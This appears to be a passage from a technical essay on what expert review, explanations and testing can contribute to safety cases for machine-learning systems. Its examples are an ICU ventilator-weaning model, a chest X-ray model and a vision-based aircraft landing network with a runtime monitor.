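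Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, wrote a partial safety argument for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient faces a continued risk of complications such as pneumonia. The part of the argument that uses expert review runs like this:

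1. **Top claim:** the model meets its safety requirement, which is that its predictions of readiness are timely.
2. **Supporting claim:** validation shows that the model meets the requirement.
3. **Supporting claim:** the model relies on medically valid factors.
4. **Two claims beneath that:** the explanation method is a reasonable choice, and the factors it ranks highly agree with clinical evidence.
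5. **Evidence:** a ranking of the model's inputs by average influence, a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, and the opinions of clinicians.

The highest-ranked inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, sex and age had almost no influence. This roughly matched what clinicians had expected, and Jia and colleagues treat the agreement as support for the claim about valid factors.

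Ward and Habli's pattern shows that the weak point is the claim about the explanation method. A ranked list is a suitable format, and clinicians are a suitable audience. But the claim about the method rests on two technical reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, and the argument cites no test of whether DeepLIFT described this network faithfully. Without such a test, the clinicians' agreement shows only that the ranking is plausible. A deletion test on the network would supply evidence of faithfulness.

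The ranking could also be faithful but hide a shortcut. Clinicians choose the ventilator mode, and they may change it once they have decided to take the patient off the machine. The model could then be inferring their decision from the settings, which would make it much less useful to a doctor who has not yet decided. An average over all patients can also hide an input that matters a lot for a few of them.

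Jia and colleagues mark other parts of the argument as unfinished. To test robustness, they used a program that altered one patient's record until the prediction reversed. It produced three altered records, each with at least five changed entries. They note that one patient is not enough. The three records also don't rule out a smaller change that would reverse the prediction.

The safety case must also justify using an opaque model. The network correctly ranked a patient who was ready against one who was not about 92% of the time, compared with 83% for logistic regression, which people can read. That gap is larger than Rudin would expect on this kind of data. However, random forests, which usually do well on tabular data, scored only 75%, so the alternatives may not have been well tuned.

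Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but can't assure safety on their own, and that a model like this will often need clinical trials. Gigiu's more recent proposal for the NHS would let safety officers verify a model using explanations that match clinical expectations, but a match shows only plausibility, which is also the weakness of the ventilator argument. The proposal's worked example is a simulated sepsis alarm, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure catches faults.

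### Four claims that review might support

Developers may offer expert review in support of several claims that need very different evidence. For the collapsed-lung model, they might be:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What expert review supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Experts looked properly for hazards | Records of the cases, reviewers, questions and objections, and the share of planted faults they found | Nearly all of it |
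| The model does not rely on chest tubes | Predictions for many patients with the tube added and removed | The suspicion, and a judgement that the tube is not a sound reason |
| Radiologists catch the model's errors in use | A trial with radiologists, wrong predictions and realistic time pressure | Little before release, then records of predictions they overruled |
| The model's failure rate is below a target | Failures counted against reliable outcomes in independent cases | Almost none |

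Good records can establish the claim that reviewers looked for hazards, because it is about what people did. Its value as evidence depends on how well they searched. Reviewers who found 18 of 20 planted faults searched better than reviewers who found six, even if neither group found anything wrong with the real model. The melanoma audit would be good evidence of a search for faults involving colour and hair, but poor evidence of a search for faults involving lesion size, which its image generators probably seldom changed.

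A developer should state the chest-tube claim as a limit, because no finite test can show that a shortcut never matters. Suppose an editor erases the tube from 300 randomly chosen X-rays, and the predicted probability never moves by more than two percentage points. By the 3/n rule, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that erasing the tube would move the prediction by more than two points in at most about 1% of such patients. A heatmap that avoids the tube can't replace this test, because Pahde and colleagues found that corrections can improve heatmaps far more than predictions. The test provides no evidence about shortcuts that nobody has named.

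A safety case that relies on radiologists to catch the model's errors needs to state what share of them they catch. If the model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, 10 errors get through when radiologists catch 90% of them, and 60 get through when they catch 40%. Experts who approved the explanations before release have not shown which rate is right. The respiratory failure trial is a reason not to assume the higher one, because heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions.

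### One failure in a billion hours

Expert review contributes least to claims about failure rates, and aviation shows how large the gap can be. For large passenger aircraft, the target is no more than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so the developer needs

3/n ≤ 10⁻⁹

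n ≥ 3 × 10⁹ hours

A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years, or 3 billion hours, without one such failure. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, put the number of commercial flights at roughly forty million a year. If these flights average two and a half hours, all the world's airliners together would need 30 years to fly that many hours, and they would all have to use the same version of the software throughout.

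Case review can't make up the difference, because one person would need about 1,900 years to review three billion explanations at 20 seconds each, and longer if she failed to recognise any faults.

Testing can support less demanding targets. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) discusses a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also watching for signs. The target is for the learned component to miss at most two signs per 10,000 flights, and 15,000 flights without a miss would support that target.

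Those flights have to be different. Pai points out that a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often it receives inputs it gets wrong. Running the same image twice adds no evidence. The taxiing system processes 12 successive images of each sign, which are so alike that they are closer to one test than to twelve.

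### Why traceability works for ordinary software

Ordinary flight software can't run for three billion hours before approval either. Pai explains that its guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require developers to follow a process for finding and correcting mistakes. The process is more rigorous when the possible consequences are more serious.

Much of this work involves tracing each part of the program to the reason it exists. Suppose an alarm is required to sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers link that requirement to a part of the design, to the lines of code that implement it, and to tests just above and below 500 feet with the wheels up and down. They also trace the links backwards to find and question any code that serves no requirement. A reviewer can read every step. This gives good grounds for believing that the program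 meets its requirements and does nothing else, though it doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion.

With a learned model, the chain of traceability breaks near the beginning. Engineers use machine learning to recognise a runway because nobody can write a rule about pixels that describes what one looks like. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the national railway, observes that part of the intended behaviour exists only in the training data. No requirement states that behaviour, so engineers have nothing to trace it to.

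The usual measures of how thoroughly software has been tested also mean little for image networks. Testers of ordinary software check that they have run every branch of the code. A typical image network performs the same calculations on every picture, so testing one picture may run nearly all the code without showing how the network will treat the next. Jia and colleagues mention counting how many of the network's units the tests activate, but note that experts dispute whether this is a suitable measure.

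### Inside a vision-based landing system

Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford, tried to restore part of the chain by examining what a landing network had learned. The network locates four key points, such as the corners, in a picture of a runway. Other software can then calculate the aircraft's position from these points and the runway's known dimensions. An error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

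The researchers trained the network on pictures from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite images. The network divides each picture into a 16-by-16 grid and describes each square with a list of 384 numbers. A very simple final step turns these lists into the four points, so nearly all of the learned skill must lie in the lists.

Individual numbers in the lists have no clear meaning, so the researchers used a program to find 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms, such that a mixture of at most eight approximates any square's list. They then sorted the patterns by how evenly each occurred across the four picture sources. Patterns about equally common in all four counted as content, on the assumption that they reflected something about runways. Patterns concentrated in one or two sources counted as style, such as a simulator's way of drawing grass. The researchers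 split the patterns at the median, so half counted as content by definition.

To check the sorting, the researchers displayed the squares in which selected patterns were strongest. The content patterns picked out runway markings, the edges of the tarmac and the horizon, while the style patterns picked out textures and flaws in the computer graphics. They then calculated how heavily the final step relied on each pattern j:

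scoreⱼ = ‖W dⱼ‖ × average of |xⱼ|

Here dⱼ is the pattern, W contains the weights of the final step, and xⱼ is the amount of the pattern in a square. A pattern scores highly if it has a lot of weight in the final step and is often strongly present. Content patterns received 82% of the total score and style patterns 18%. The paper's abstract describes this as "almost all", which somewhat overstates the result.

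The 82% is also hard to interpret. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80%, although its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain this difference in accuracy. Part of the high score may come from the method, since it favors common patterns, which may be more evenly spread across the sources.

They also built a monitor that runs during the approach. It checks which patterns are present in the parts of the picture that the network used, and advises discarding the result if too few of the expected patterns appear. A pattern's presence can raise the monitor's confidence but never lower it. One version needed only 34 of the 512 patterns, 78% of them content. Given one picture with the runway in view and one with all four runway corners out of view, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time.

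Valentin and colleagues read EASA's guidance as calling for monitoring of a system's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. Engineers already have methods for the first two. The researchers claim to address the third, for which a monitor of internal features would supply a method, and they describe their work as the first concrete evidence of this kind. However, the objectives they cite belong to EASA's guidance on human factors, so applying them to patterns inside a network is their own interpretation.

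The study gives a certification reviewer something to inspect beyond test scores, but not yet enough to approve a landing system. The researchers did not remove patterns to see whether the predicted points moved, so the reliance scores lack the deletion test that an ordinary attribution would need. They also warn that if all four sources share a quirk, such as clear skies, the method will count it as content. The pictures that the monitor had to reject all had the runway's corners out of view, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect fog or a dirty lens.

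Expert review could strengthen this work as it did the melanoma audit. Pilots who did not know how the program had sorted the patterns could describe each one and say whether a landing should depend on it. The developer would then test their answers by removing the patterns. Even if every answer proved correct, the evidence would support only the claim that the network uses sensible features. The test set contained 47,472 pictures. If the pictures had been independent and the network had made no dangerous errors on them, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about one in 16,000.

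### Containing the network

Other designers assume that the network will make mistakes, and they prevent those mistakes from having any effect. The safety nets by Christensen and colleagues do this by pairing a network that compresses a table of collision-avoidance advice with a stored list of corrections for the grid points the network gets wrong. In flight, the software checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

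A better network needs a shorter list and therefore less memory, but even with a poor one, the design gives correct advice at every grid point. The horizontal version takes up about 5 megabytes and the vertical version about 223, compared with 4 gigabytes for the table that a full system would need.

The guarantee has limits. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified versions of the real systems, and one part of a full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 54,000. Their method also doesn't check the spaces between grid points. They describe an earlier design that used formal proofs to cover whole regions, but its creators applied it to only a small part of the problem. The method can only make the network match the table, so engineers still have to show that the table's advice is safe.

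Nobody can list every possible view of a runway, so a landing system needs another way to contain its camera network's errors. Suppose the network is dangerously wrong in one flight hour out of 32,000, and a conventional navigation check fails equally often. If the failures are independent, both happen in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could support each failure rate with 96,000 failure-free hours of testing, which is a realistic amount.

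The calculation depends entirely on the monitor failing independently of the network. Valentin and colleagues' monitor reads the same internal features as the network it checks, so one misleading feature could make both fail. A satellite-navigation receiver would be a more independent check, because a strange shadow on the runway would not affect it. Containment also requires a safe response to a rejected result. Delseny and colleagues note that a pilot who has to take over must understand the situation and her options very quickly, and an explanation of the network's internal logic could hinder her.

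### Explanations as a route to certification

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that regulators should rely more on explanations, moving from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". When a conventional machine fails, investigators can usually trace the cause. A model's good test scores don't help them do this, and the scores reveal little about rare conditions that the tests left out. A model is more likely to work in new conditions if explanations show that it relies on physically meaningful features.

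Vinuesa and colleagues propose that engineers check a model's explanations in three ways. Engineers would compare the explanations with physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. They would also examine how explanations change under extreme or unfamiliar conditions, to find faults before accuracy drops. Finally, they would treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. Vinuesa and colleagues do not report any system certified this way.

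Delseny and colleagues raised the main objection in 2021. They accepted that a precise and correct explanation would help an authority assess a model, but saw no guarantee that anyone could produce one. They wrote that concrete methods for showing that an explanation was correct were "still lacking". They did not settle how far certification needs explanations, or what would make one acceptable.

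Researchers have since answered part of this objection. A developer can often show that an explanation is false, or that it is right about a particular feature, by planting shortcuts, by applying Matton and colleagues' measure to written rationales, or by using a model that makes its own heatmaps, like the one by Wienholt and colleagues.

Showing that an explanation omits nothing important is much harder than showing that what it includes is correct, and it matters more in certification. An explanation of a landing network could be right about the runway's edges but omit that a low sun shifts the predicted corners. Experts also lack an agreed standard for comparing explanation methods. Jia and colleagues cite one evaluation in which plain gradients and Grad-CAM both passed, and another in which Grad-CAM did well but plain gradients did not stand out.

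Vinuesa and colleagues partly agree, warning that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation. Comparison with physical laws is the most convincing of their three proposals, because the laws do not depend on the model or on the reviewer's taste. But medicine has few laws as firm as the conservation of energy, and the insulin study, where medical constraints changed only the explanations, shows the risk of using medical knowledge instead.

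Using inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty is less promising, because a model can produce the same misleading reason every time, as Bolla and colleagues' results for MiniMax suggest.

The French objection therefore still applies to certifying a critical system based on explanations that look right, but it no longer rules out using a tested explanation as evidence for a narrow claim, such as the one about chest tubes.

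### What can void the evidence

Expert approval doesn't support even a narrow claim if the reviewers would have approved a faulty model too. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and reviewers approve 95% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones. Their approval lowers the chance that a model is faulty only from 20% to about 17%. If they approved 30% of faulty models instead, the chance would fall to about 7%. These figures are invented, but a developer can estimate real approval rates by mixing planted faults and deliberately false explanations into the review.

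Confirmation bias makes reviewers more likely to approve faulty models. A clinician who sees a ranking of a ventilator model's inputs can easily think of a reason for each input's position. She is less likely to rationalise if she writes down the ranking she expects before seeing the model's. People who built the model, or whose employer wants to sell it, have a further reason to be lenient. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited third party examine the finished safety case. This helps, but an outside reviewer who sees only the cases and explanations that the developer selected still depends on the developer, so she should choose at least some of the cases herself.

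Several pieces of evidence may also share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions against pooling evidence without considering whether it is independent. A developer might report that the model agrees with radiologists' diagnoses, that its heatmaps match radiologists' outlines, and that a panel of radiologists approved its explanations. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of collapsed lung, all three results could look good even though the model misses it too. Evidence from later scans or patients' recovery would be more useful than another radiologist's opinion.

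Model updates can void evidence that was sound when the experts gave it. Jia and colleagues say that developers must generate explanations again whenever the model changes. The safety case should therefore name the exact version, and state which changes cancel which results:

| Change | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|
| Retrained or edited model | Faithfulness and shortcut tests, failure rate, and the user trial if the errors have changed |
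| New scanner, hospital or type of patient | Failure rate and shortcut tests on the new images |
| New explanation method or display | Faithfulness tests and the user trial |
| Less experienced users | User trial |

Changing a model in response to a review can invalidate part of that review. If radiologists find that a model relies on chest tubes and the developer retrains it, their other findings describe a version the hospital won't use. Retraining may have removed some faults and introduced others. The developer can keep the experts' descriptions of the images, which don't depend on the model, but has to repeat the tests.

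Hospitals that use a language model over the internet have less control. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice. Unless the contract fixes the version, the hospital may not know when its evidence stopped applying. Gigiu suggests monitoring explanations after release and investigating if the reasons they give start to change. That could reveal an unannounced update, but steady explanations would not show that the model had stayed the same. The hospital should also regularly run a fixed set of cases with known outcomes, and suspend the claims in its safety case if the answers change by more than it has allowed for.
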